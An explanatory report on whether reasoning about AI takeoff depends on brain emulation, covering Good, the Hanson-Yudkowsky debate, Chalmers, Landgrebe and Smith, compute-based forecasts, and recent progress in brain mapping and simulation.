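# Whether reasoning about AI takeoff requires brain emulation first

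## AI takeoff, brain emulation and how they came to be discussed together

AI takeoff is the period in which machine intelligence goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Writers disagree about how long it would last and about what counts as "fast". In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes, hours or days, and moderate if it takes months or years. In this report, "fast" is broader and covers anything from a few days to a few years. In whole brain emulation, which is a separate idea, engineers would scan a particular person's brain, build a software model of it, and run the model so that it behaved as that person would. Nobody has yet done this with a human brain.

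Reasoning about AI takeoff does not require brain emulation first, although some early analyses worked through the case of emulation in detail. Machine intelligence may be possible whether or not anyone can copy a brain, and it may arrive before any copied brain does. Analysts can also reason about the speed of a takeoff by comparing it with past economic growth, writing equations for research that feeds back on itself, modeling the bottlenecks, and measuring how much AI research AI systems already do. However, emulation did supply some assumptions, chiefly that a machine worker could do everything a human researcher does. An analyst who drops emulation has to defend that assumption on other grounds or do without it.

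### The basic terms

The best-known argument for a self-reinforcing AI takeoff predates the term. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good called the expected result an "intelligence explosion". He wanted this to happen soon, and he opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

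The argument depends heavily on the word "every" in the definition, because a machine that beat everyone at chess, law and poetry but could not design a computer would not start an intelligence explosion. The argument also suggests that machines would keep improving but doesn't establish how quickly. If each improvement is much harder to find than the one before, better designers may still take decades over each step. And it starts with a machine that already surpasses people, so it doesn't explain how to build the first one. Good thought designers would need to understand more about "the human brain or human thought or both", and he offered his own theory of how groups of brain cells store meanings and memories. He treated the brain as something to learn from, and his argument does not involve scanning one.

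An intelligence explosion is a takeoff driven by recursive self-improvement, the loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. For example, a system might find a cheaper way to train systems like itself. Its developers could then use the method to train a more capable successor, which would find the next saving sooner. If human engineers instead took AI from human level to far beyond it simply by buying more chips each year, that would be a takeoff but not an intelligence explosion.

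*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) includes an analogy for this loop that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, made in 2008. If a laborer pushes a wheelbarrow at constant speed, the graph of distance against time is a straight line. If the wheelbarrow's speed is instead proportional to the distance it has already covered, the graph is an exponential curve. Yudkowsky thought that human science had never closed the loop in this way, because scientists improve their theories and instruments while their brains stay the same. The first person to invent Bayes's theorem, a rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence, could not rewrite their own brain to follow it, whereas an AI that could rewrite its own code would not have this limitation.

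*If Uploads Come First*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1994), compares emulation to "porting", or moving a program to a new kind of computer. A programmer who knows the language of the original can port a program without understanding how it does its job. Similarly, engineers would need a good model of how small brain units, such as synapses or single cells, change state as they interact with their neighbors, and a map of all the units and connections in one actual brain. They would not need a theory of how thinking arises from them. In Horgan's interview *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson later makes the same point, saying it is enough to know how each type of cell processes signals.

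In 1994, Hanson used a contract lawyer as one of his examples. If engineers emulated her, the program would know contract law on its first day of work, and so would a second copy. Hanson called such a software person an "upload" at the time and a "bot" in 2008, and has since usually used "em", short for emulation.

De novo AI is machine intelligence that people build by programming or training rather than by copying a brain. Yudkowsky used the phrase in 2008 to mark the contrast with emulation. Chess programs and language models are both de novo AI. A language model learns from human writing, but it is not a copy of any writer's brain. The debaters of 2008 more often spoke of "hand-coded" AI, because they pictured programmers building a mind from a few large insights and many small ones. That term fits today's systems badly, since they acquire most of their abilities in training, while "de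 novo" covers both hand-coded and trained systems.

### From an essay on uploads to a debate on takeoff

"If Uploads Come First", Hanson's 1994 essay in the magazine *Extropy*, is conditional, as its title indicates. Its first argument, under the heading "If A.I. Is Hard", starts from the assumption that designing an intelligence from scratch is one of the hardest design tasks people ever face. Computers with roughly the power of a human brain might then exist well before anyone knew how to program them to think. If models of small brain units became good enough during that interval, people would get human-level software by copying a brain. The rest of the essay describes the society that would follow, in which workers multiply rapidly and wages fall.

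Hanson chose the upload scenario partly because an economist could analyze it. Most visions of the future, he wrote, become unclear because so many other changes may come first. Uploads seemed to him an exception, a sharp transition whose consequences one could work out regardless of what preceded it. He also thought the scenario rather likely.

Brain emulation and Good's argument were brought together in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, where Hanson and Yudkowsky both wrote. They exchanged opening posts in June, and the main debate ran from mid-November into December, with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller. They debated whether a generally intelligent AI could raise its own abilities very quickly, which they called "foom", a word from comic books. On 18 November Hanson summarized their positions. He wrote that both thought machine intelligence would more likely than not appear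 within a century, and that both considered hand-coding and emulation feasible ways to get there. They differed modestly over which would succeed first, with Hanson guessing emulation and Yudkowsky hand-coding. Their largest disagreement was over the chance that a single hand-coded program would jump without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put that chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. So Hanson, at least, treated which technology comes first and how sudden a takeoff would be as separate questions from the beginning.

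Four days later he brought the two subjects together in a post titled "Emulations Go Foom". He approached takeoff through "the AI scenario I understand best", in which competing firms bring emulations into the economy. Shulman replied the same day in "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff", pointing out that a firm with affordable emulations could set emulated engineers to work on making emulation cheaper still. The scenario then also involved recursive self-improvement, since the engineers would be improving the software they ran on.

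Yudkowsky doubted that this was the right subject. He replied that emulations belong to the "modified-human family" rather than the AI family, and that Hanson's scenario struck him as "more of the same but faster". Hanson had supposed that engineers could cut the cost of running an emulation by several orders of magnitude without driving it insane, and Yudkowsky conceded that anyone with the skill to do that could also upgrade its mind. Hanson noted that his scenario assumed emulation "without other forms of machine intelligence", and that other scenarios would need posts of their own.

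Yudkowsky's own account did not involve emulation. In his post of 1 December 2008, *Recursive Self-Improvement*, he claimed that any process that can make significant progress in developing other processes should either flatline or "foom" when applied to itself. He thought steady progress at a human pace was the least likely outcome.

Hanson and Yudkowsky continued their blog debate in person in 2011, and two years later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, published the exchange as a book. It included a summary by Kaj Sotala and a new technical report, in which Yudkowsky returned to Good's 1965 paper and recast the problem as one of growth, asking what return a mind gets from using its thinking to become a better thinker. Other writers continued to discuss emulation alongside de novo AI. For example, an online group reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence* covered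 the two routes in one session. The notes for that session, *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, include an objection from the physicist Richard Jones, who argues that an emulation would have to simulate the brain down to its molecules and that the project is infeasible.

### Three meanings of "requires emulation first"

If Jones is right that no one will ever emulate a human brain, how much of the reasoning about takeoff would we have to discard? That depends on what "requires emulation first" means, and the phrase has at least three meanings.

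1. Emulation may be a premise. On this reading, the case that machine intelligence is possible at all rests on the possibility of copying a brain, a thought that figures in an argument by the philosopher David Chalmers. If Jones is right, a case built only on that premise loses its support.
2. Emulation may be an earlier event. On this reading, emulations must arrive in history before any other machine intelligence can. If Jones is right, anyone who holds this view has to conclude that machine intelligence will never arrive.
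3. Emulation may be the model from which analysts work out the rest. On this reading, one has to understand the emulation case before one can reason about other kinds of AI. Jones's objection does no damage here. Physics students learn mechanics from frictionless planes that nobody can build, and an impossible emulation could serve economists in the same way.

A person can hold one of these views and reject the others, as Hanson came close to doing in 2008. He expected emulations to arrive first, but this was a guess about timing, and he accepted hand-coding as another feasible route to machine intelligence. He also didn't think that one had to work out the emulation case before saying anything about the future. He based his own forecast of the next great change in economic growth on the pattern of earlier ones, and described the historical account behind it as "largely agnostic" about which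 innovations had caused them. Conversely, an economist could expect trained AI systems decades before the first brain emulation and still insist that the emulation case is the only one clear enough to learn from.

The main question is whether reasoning about AI takeoff has to start with brain emulation. Whether and when a brain can be copied is a separate question for neuroscience and engineering, and the answer could change without clarifying how to reason about a language model that writes AI research code. The case for starting with emulation is harder to dismiss, because emulation does make the analysis easier. An economist can assume that an emulation has roughly the abilities of the person scanned, treat it as labor, compare its running cost with a wage, and ask what happens when there are a million copies. AI that isn't copied from a brain offers no such starting assumption about its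 abilities. It may write excellent code but be poor at deciding which experiment to run, in which case the phrase "a million AI researchers" has no clear meaning.

Hanson later planned an analysis that did not rely on emulation. His May 2015 research plan, filed with George Mason University's *Proposal Budget Summary*, lists three forms that the first human-level AI might take: emulations, a steady accumulation of software tools, or a breakthrough in the design of minds. He had already drafted a book on emulations, and he asked for three years to study the software-tools case. He would start from existing models of what software costs to write and what it is worth, and compare the results with his emulation work only at the end. He expected one part of the analysis to be easier than it was for emulations. A half-finished emulation has little economic value, so an emulation economy would arrive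 suddenly and be hard to forecast, whereas software below human level already earns money and its progress can be tracked. The plan was only a proposal, and Hanson cited the emulation book as evidence that his general approach could work, so emulation had given him practice. But the plan used no result about emulations as an input, which counts against the view that one must work out the emulation case first.

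Setting emulation aside is a choice of method and doesn't imply that takeoff will be fast. The 2008 debate contains arguments that don't involve emulation, and they reach quite different conclusions. Hanson's growth forecast was that the next transition would take a few years at most, after which the economy would double every week to month. Yudkowsky's argument about self-improvement allowed for either a flat line or an explosion, depending on whether the AI was strong enough to make useful changes to itself. Hanson also cited Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. The team set out to build tools that would help it build better tools, the kind of loop that is supposed to explode, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. The fast scenario that Shulman described, by contrast, relied on emulations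 throughout.

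## Does the case for machine intelligence depend on copying a brain?

David Chalmers gave brain copying an explicit place in the case for machine intelligence. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's idea of an intelligence explosion into a list of premises, which makes it easier to see where copying a brain comes in. He distinguished three grades of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument runs as follows:

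1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++, before too long.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. Each line of the argument is also qualified by "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a collective decision not to build such machines. Chalmers named the three premises equivalence, extension and amplification.

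### The emulation argument and the alternatives to it

Emulation enters as support for the equivalence premise, the claim that there will be AI at all. Chalmers's emulation argument has three premises of its own:

- The human brain is a machine.
- We will have the capacity to emulate this machine, before long.
- If we emulate this machine, there will be AI.

It follows that, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long. Chalmers used "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways, and he thought every organ of the body fits that description. He gave two reasons to expect that we will be able to emulate the brain. First, a simulation can follow physical processes at the smallest scale as closely as we like, and simulating all of those processes would emulate the whole brain. Second, biologists keep getting better at understanding and simulating living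 systems, with no obvious limit.

The last premise is true almost by definition, because Chalmers measured intelligence purely by behavior and an emulation would roughly reproduce a person's patterns of behavior. He could therefore set aside the objection, made by the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block, that an emulation might act like a person and still have no mind. Their objection matters little for a takeoff, because a machine with no inner life could still design a better machine.

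Others have argued that the brain does things no ordinary computer program can do. The physicist Roger Penrose, for example, thinks it relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures. Chalmers answered that his argument does not require AI to be an ordinary computer. If the brain uses such processes, engineers could build a device that uses them too. His "emulation" is therefore broader than whole brain emulation in software.

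Chalmers's second argument for the equivalence premise doesn't depend on copying a brain. Evolution produced human-level intelligence mechanically and without foresight. People have foresight, so they should be able to produce intelligence too, and much faster. In a commentary on the paper, Shulman and Bostrom raised the problem that intelligence may evolve on only a tiny fraction of planets. Any creature able to ask how easily intelligence evolves would be living on one of those planets, so our existence is poor evidence that it evolves easily. They also noted that some intelligence seems to have evolved independently, for instance in octopuses, which is evidence that luck alone doesn't explain it.

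These doubts led Chalmers to give the evolutionary argument "a secondary role" and the emulation argument the primary one in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), his response to 26 commentaries. This is the best evidence that his case relies on brain copying. But he added that one sound argument for the equivalence premise is enough. He treats emulation as a sufficient route to AI and never claimed it was necessary. If the emulation argument fails, the equivalence premise loses its main support but may still be true.

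Chalmers also listed direct programming and machine learning as possible routes to AI, though he didn't make a separate argument from either. He doubted that direct programming would succeed but did not rule out machine learning, which he described as creating an initial system and a learning algorithm that lead to AI when exposed to the right environment. Developers build language models in roughly this way today. Readers in 2026 can examine what this route has produced rather than take its promise largely on trust, as they had to in 2010.

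Several commentators disputed the emulation argument directly. *Introduction* (Awret, 2012), which opened the journal's special issue on Chalmers's paper, reports that the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield rejected both the claim that the brain is a machine and the claim that we will be able to emulate it. The theorist Arkady Plotnitsky denied that anyone can simulate the smallest physical processes arbitrarily closely. Hanson accepted all three of Chalmers's main premises, but for quite different reasons. He based the expectation of human-level AI more on long-run economic trends than on Good's loop of machines designing machines.

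### Getting past human level

The extension premise, the step from AI to AI+, depends on what Chalmers called an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning looks extendible because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Ordinary human reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible.

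Brain emulation is the main support for the equivalence premise, but it is also the route that causes the most trouble for the extension premise. It has the same defect as reproduction, because once an emulation behaves as the original person would, improving its accuracy only makes it a closer copy of that person. Chalmers concluded that emulation "will not on its own suffice for AI+". It could still help. Emulated researchers on fast hardware, or in large groups, might find another route sooner than we would. Engineers might also modify an emulation to make it more intelligent, or study it to learn how thinking works. In each case, getting past human level would require something besides copying.

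The amplification premise, from AI+ to AI++, depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If returns diminish instead, so that a 10% gain in one generation leads to a 5% gain in the next, then 2.5%, and so on, the total gain levels off at about 21%. Chalmers thought diminishing returns might be the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion. Whether they occur depends on how hard it is to design better minds, which we would not learn by emulating an existing one.

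The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method extends without limit. Chalmers replied that extendibility plays no role in this step, since he expected more intelligent systems to find new methods. Emulation comes up once more in the 2010 paper, where he considered whether humans might fall just short of the level needed to build a mind better than their own. He pointed to our apparent capacity to emulate brains and then improve on them, and also to our ability to program, so even here his argument doesn't rest on emulation alone.

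Chalmers also showed that the argument can work without assuming that intelligence is a single measurable thing. It can use any capacity G, possibly programming ability, for which improvements in G bring at least proportionate improvements in the ability to create systems with G. If people can build a system that programs better than they do, and that system can build a better one in turn, then programming ability explodes. Whether scientific reasoning also improves depends on how closely it is correlated with programming ability. Chalmers warned that correlations found in humans may not hold in machines.

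Leaving out emulation makes the argument harder here, because an emulation of a good scientist who programs well would inherit both abilities from the original. Anyone who reasons about trained systems instead has to show that the abilities go together.

### The claim that only a copy would do

Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith hold the view that Chalmers avoided, namely that emulation is the only possible route. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argued that AI equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. The computer scientist William Rapaport laid out the steps of their argument in a reply, which can be condensed to four:

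1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to create a software emulation of the human "neurocognitive system".
3. Such an emulation would need a mathematical model that predicts the system's behavior, and nobody can construct a model of that kind for a complex system.
4. Therefore human-level AI is impossible.

If this argument is sound, machine intelligence requires brain emulation, and brain emulation is impossible, so there will be no AI takeoff.

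Landgrebe and Smith are closer to Chalmers than their conclusion suggests. They are materialists, and in *Why machines do not understand* (2023) they even granted that if the mind were just a machine, emulating it would only be a matter of time. But they use "machine" more narrowly than Chalmers does, to mean what they call a logic system, whose behavior explicit equations can capture. Every part of a brain could be lawful, as Chalmers requires, without the brain being a logic system. They disagree with Chalmers over whether we can ever get equations that capture the brain's behavior.

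Landgrebe and Smith's main reason for thinking that we can't is that complex systems are non-ergodic. They explain the term in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) with a gamble from Ole Peters's work on economics. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average of the two is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large crowd of players grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins one round and loses the next ends up with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original stake, a loss of about 5% a round. In the long run, almost every player's wealth falls towards zero while the crowd's average rises. A process is non-ergodic when the average over many cases differs in this way from what happens to one case over time. Landgrebe and Smith think that brains and their surroundings are non-ergodic in ways far less tractable than this gamble, and that past data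 are therefore a poor guide to what such systems will do next.

They also answered Chalmers's argument from physics. Even if a computer could in principle simulate any physical system, someone would have to supply the equations and the starting state, which for a brain means roughly 10<sup>26</sup> interacting particles and an environment that keeps affecting them. This is a strong objection to copying a brain particle by particle, but a weaker one to Chalmers's actual premise, which requires only enough detail to reproduce approximate patterns of behavior. A model of cells and their connections might provide that detail without measurements of individual particles, though whether it would is an open question in neuroscience.

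Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objected that Landgrebe and Smith had shown at most that no currently known mathematics can model the brain, not that no mathematics ever could. Alan Turing's result on the halting problem is an impossibility of the stronger kind, because it proves that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. Landgrebe and Smith offer no comparable proof, and they rely partly on the judgment of eminent physicists that the necessary revolution in mathematics will not come.

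Rapaport's other objection matters more here because it concerns the claim that emulation is the only way to build machine intelligence. He distinguished emulating a system, which means going through the same internal steps, from simulating it, which can mean just producing the same outputs from the same inputs. He wrote that most AI researchers would be content with simulation, and that a machine only has to fall somewhere within the range of human ability. He compared Landgrebe and Smith's argument to saying that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder and that no ladder is long enough. Someone could accept everything they say about the brain and still think machine intelligence is possible by other means.

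Rapaport also accused Landgrebe and Smith of demanding a perfect model when people get by with partial ones. They reply that their argument does not require perfection, and that we have no idea how to model even a parrot's response to a new situation at any level of exactness. This answers the complaint about perfection, but it doesn't show that a machine has to respond to new situations the way a parrot or a person does.

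Their 2026 paper contains an argument that does not depend on the brain. Machine learning fits a model to examples, and the usual guarantees that the model will do well on new cases assume that those cases come from the same distribution as the examples. That assumption fails if the world keeps changing in irregular ways. The argument applies to any trained system, whether or not its designers studied the brain, but it establishes only that there is no guarantee. A system without one can still succeed often enough to do research, as human scientists do.

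### What present AI systems show

Landgrebe and Smith (2019) argued in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* that no mathematical model can capture the behavior found in human dialogue, so no program can produce it and human-level AI is impossible. They did expect useful dialogue systems that fell short of this standard. Language models are mathematical models that nobody made by copying a brain, and they now hold long conversations on almost any subject. Landgrebe and Smith still classify them as narrow AI, arguing that they respond only from patterns in their training data. Even if they are right, developers have made a lot of progress on human dialogue without a model of the brain, which counts against the claim that emulation is the only way to achieve it.

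Test scores are harder to interpret. Developers long cited SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems from public code repositories, on which the best systems scored near 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on it. As Landgrebe and Smith recount, the company had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. It also found that leading models could reproduce some of the reference solutions, which suggests the answers had been in their training data. Leading models scored roughly 23% on SWE-bench Pro, a newer test designed to limit such leaks, when it was released. Later models have done much better.

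Leaked answers make models look more capable than they are, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions, which makes models look less capable. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that part of the drop in scores on SWE-bench Pro reflects its longer and harder problems. They also write that the failure of a benchmark does not show that the capability is absent.

They also predict that machines will fail to cope with tests whose material is unfamiliar and constantly renewed. But in the same paper they report that models keep making measurable, though smaller, progress on tests that resist leaks. We would not expect that progress if trained systems could only repeat what they had seen. It is far from enough to show that a trained system can do everything a human researcher does, but Chalmers's equivalence premise requires only a machine at least as intelligent as an average human.

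### The brain as a yardstick

Even someone who doesn't intend to copy a brain may want to know how much computing it does. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith compared several ways to estimate the brain's computing power. One starts from the synapses, the junctions through which brain cells signal to each other. A brain has roughly 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, and each passes on an average of 0.1 to 1 signals per second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 FLOP to do the work of each signal, the total is between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second would be enough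 to match the brain's performance on tasks, given the right software. He warned that this software might be very hard to create.

Simulating the brain's cells probably takes far more computing than matching what the brain can do. In their 2008 study of brain emulation, which Chalmers cited, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated about 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second for a model of the brain as a network of signaling cells, and about 10<sup>22</sup> for one that also follows the electrical behavior within each cell. The second figure is ten million times Carlsmith's 10<sup>15</sup>. Simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator likewise takes vastly more computing than doing the sums, because most of the computing goes into reproducing how the device works. Carlsmith's number could therefore be roughly right even if emulation turned out to be infeasible.

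Ajeya Cotra, then also at Open Philanthropy, used such estimates in *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020) to forecast when developers could afford to train an AI system with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution's. She assumed that running such a system would take broadly as much computing as a brain does, and considered several hypotheses about how much computing it would take to train one. The low end started from the computing a brain does while a person grows up, which is 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP if it runs at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second for about a billion seconds, or 32 years. The high end was the computing done by all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history, which she estimated at around 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP. She gave most of the weight to hypotheses in between, which extrapolated from how much training existing neural networks need as they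 get larger.

Cotra combined these with projections of cheaper hardware, better algorithms and higher spending, and arrived at a median date of around 2050. In 2022 she revised her own median to about 2040. Both forecasts used the brain only as a measure of computing power, so neither required anyone to scan or understand one.

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021), Yudkowsky objected to basing AI forecasts on biology at all. He argued that a thinking machine will probably use a different mechanism from the brain's, so the brain's use of a resource is a poor guide to how much the machine will need. The brain runs on about 20 watts, for example, but nobody would forecast AI for the year in which engineers could first supply a computer with 20 watts. The computing required depends on how well people understand what they are building, which biological estimates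 leave out. Yudkowsky had once relied on hardware trends himself. Chalmers noted that Yudkowsky had predicted a singularity by 2021 in a 1996 essay, which Yudkowsky later marked obsolete. Chalmers shared the underlying worry because he thought software was a bigger bottleneck than hardware.

Holden Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, replied that he used Cotra's framework to put loose bounds on the date and didn't expect it to identify a specific year. Her forecast also allowed for better algorithms and spread its probability over many orders of magnitude of training compute. This is a reasonable defense of using the brain as a rough guide to scale, and it concedes much of Yudkowsky's point about precision. A range from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP is so wide that the date depends mostly on how an analyst weights the hypotheses within it, and those weights can't be read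 off the brain.

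## Must emulations arrive before other machine intelligence?

Hanson expected emulations to arrive before other machine intelligence, though he never claimed that they had to. He based this on forecasts of how soon engineers could copy a human brain and how soon anyone could match human ability without copying one. His dates for emulation still look reasonable, but those he gave for other AI now look far too late.

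### What an emulation needs

In May 2007, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford held a workshop on what it would take to emulate a human brain. The resulting roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), sets out three requirements. Engineers must be able to scan a brain, interpret the scan to build a software model, and run the model on a large enough computer.

The scan has to pick out the thinnest nerve fibers, which are about 50 nanometers wide, roughly a thousandth the width of a human hair. Most workshop participants thought this would take a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometers. Researchers get this resolution by cutting a dead brain into very thin slices and imaging each one, so the scan destroys the original.

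To interpret the images, software has to follow each cell from slice to slice, find its synapses and estimate their strengths. It also needs equations for how each type of cell responds to signals. Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels of detail for such a model, from broad mental functions down to quantum physics. The workshop favored levels four to six. A level-four model tracks when each cell fires, and a level-six model also tracks voltages, currents and chemical concentrations inside the cell.

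The plan assumes that below some level of detail, the finer details stop mattering. This is true of computers, since an emulator can copy a chip's logic and ignore the electric currents, but not of a turbulent fluid, where small eddies keep changing the large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom conceded that whole brain emulation is infeasible if the brain resembles the fluid in this respect.

They also distinguished a generic emulation, which behaves and learns as humans in general do, from an individual emulation, which keeps most of a particular person's memories and skills. Hanson's emulated contract lawyer has to be an individual emulation.

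### Brain maps and simulations in 2025 and 2026

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) reviews what neuroscientists had achieved since the roadmap. Maximilian Schons, the physician who led the project, then gave his own estimates of cost and time in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026). The table below shows how much harder the work becomes as brains get larger.

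| Animal | Neurons | Wiring maps | Leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | about 300 | complete for ten worms | crawling in a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | complete for more than one adult brain | some feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | about 70 million | about a cubic millimeter, still with errors to correct | part of the visual cortex |
| Human | about 86 billion | about a cubic millimeter | every neuron, but with guessed wiring |

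Mapping has improved most. The first worm map, published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron, and recent maps of small animals cost about $100 per neuron. Even so, the fly map took hundreds of scientists six years, according to the McGovern Institute, a brain research center at MIT. Much of that effort goes into proofreading, in which people check whether software has traced each cell correctly. A fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes to check, and a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more.

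In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, estimated that a map of a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for proofreading. Google has since released a tracing program, PATHFINDER, that Schons credits with cutting human proofreading by a factor of about 80. The same reduction across a whole mouse brain would lower the proofreading cost to roughly $90–260 million. Schons now expects a first mouse brain map to cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, assuming that software takes over nearly all the proofreading. A first human brain map would cost about $100 billion at current equipment prices. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) gives a similar estimate, in which costs fall toward $1 per neuron by 2030, or $86 billion for a human brain.

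Researchers are much further from knowing what the mapped cells do. A wiring map shows which neurons connect, but not exactly how strongly they affect each other or when they fire, so modelers also need recordings from living brains. The best recordings of the roundworm cover about half its neurons, for a few minutes, while the worm is held still. In mice, microscopes can record about a million neurons about 20 times a second. Recording every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second, the rate Schons uses, would produce almost a million times as much data per second. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings of large brains to remain incomplete for the foreseeable future. Modelers would then have to infer how cells behave from their structure and chemistry, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

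The largest brain simulation shows why computing power isn't the main obstacle to emulation. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated all 86 billion neurons of a human brain on 14,000 graphics processors, covering about five minutes of brain time at 1/120 of real speed. But the simulation isn't a copy of anyone's brain, because the team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

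The best fly model is built from the real wiring map of a fly's brain. When the Berkeley group that made it fed simulated sugar signals to its taste neurons, the resulting activity roughly matched recordings from real flies. However, most of the virtual brain was inactive during the test, and the model doesn't fly, court or learn.

The failure to learn matters most for takeoff. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo whose author made rough estimates with help from the language model Claude, reports that most demonstrations keep the strength of every synapse fixed. An emulation built that way might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form new memories. A scientist with the same limitation could not follow an experiment from one day to the next.

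### When a human emulation might arrive

In May 2026 the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* repeated an estimate of three to eight years for full emulations of a fruit fly and a larval zebrafish. If emulation succeeds with a brain of that size, Schons expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic and says the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years. The human budget also depends on mapping getting cheaper, since the map alone would exceed it at current prices.

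Other forecasts fall within that range. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) simulated many histories of the necessary technologies and found a significant chance of emulation before 2064, if it is feasible. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the October 2025 estimate for *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full* (2019) was November 2073.

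These dates may not apply to the kind of emulation Hanson had in mind. Schons expects the first human model to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains. It would not have the lawyer's training, so someone would have to teach it.

The first emulations may also be too expensive to employ. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that the computing for one would cost about $40,000 an hour, compared with $200 an hour for a senior professional. Even if the emulation worked five times as fast as the professional, the same work would cost 40 times as much. The estimate depends on uncertain assumptions about how much detail the model needs, and computing may become much cheaper by the 2040s.

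### Hanson's reasons for expecting emulations first

Hanson asked AI researchers how far their own subfields had moved toward human ability in the previous 20 years, and they typically answered 5 to 10%. At that rate, covering the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. In *The Age of Em*, a talk on his 2016 book of that name, Hanson said that even the worst case for emulation looked like roughly a century. He therefore thought emulations would probably come first.

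The researchers' answers are weak evidence. They were estimating how much of the work needed for a program to match a person had been done, and nobody knew how much remained. Experts can describe past progress in their field accurately and still be badly wrong about that fraction.

The calculation also assumes that progress continues at the same pace. Hanson gives his reasons for this in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, published by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts. He thought innovation consists mostly of many small advances, and pointed out that citations in academic fields are not concentrated in a few major breakthroughs. He estimated that human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several.

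At the pace the researchers described, a typical subfield would have moved only another 2.5 to 5 percentage points toward human ability in the decade after Hanson's book. Instead, developers went from programs that could barely sustain a conversation to models that discuss almost any subject and fix real software. The length of the tasks that AI systems can finish has recently been doubling within months. At least in language and programming, progress seems to have been faster than the researchers' estimate implied.

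Hanson's estimate is partly defensible because it was for a typical subfield, and some subfields, such as the control of robot hands, may have moved more slowly than language. He also remembered earlier demonstrations that had seemed just as impressive for their time but hadn't led to human-level AI. But he calculated as if each subfield had to advance separately. Training large neural networks improved translation, programming and image recognition together, so the past pace of separate subfields was a poor guide to later progress.

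None of this proves that AI will match people at everything before 2100. But for emulations to come first, AI would have to stay below human level until someone completed the long program of mapping, recording and testing that Schons describes. That is still possible, but recent progress makes it much less likely than Hanson's centuries-long forecast implied.

### Copying a complex system or building a new one

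Hanson had another argument that didn't depend on the researchers' estimates. Bacteria, cities, languages and legal codes have all built up intricate details that fit their surroundings. People who want a better version usually adapt the existing one, because starting again would lose too much of that detail. Hanson thought the human mind had built up such details too, and that the economy had adapted to human minds in many ways. He concluded that a new kind of mind that inherited those details would have a strong advantage over one that engineers designed from scratch.

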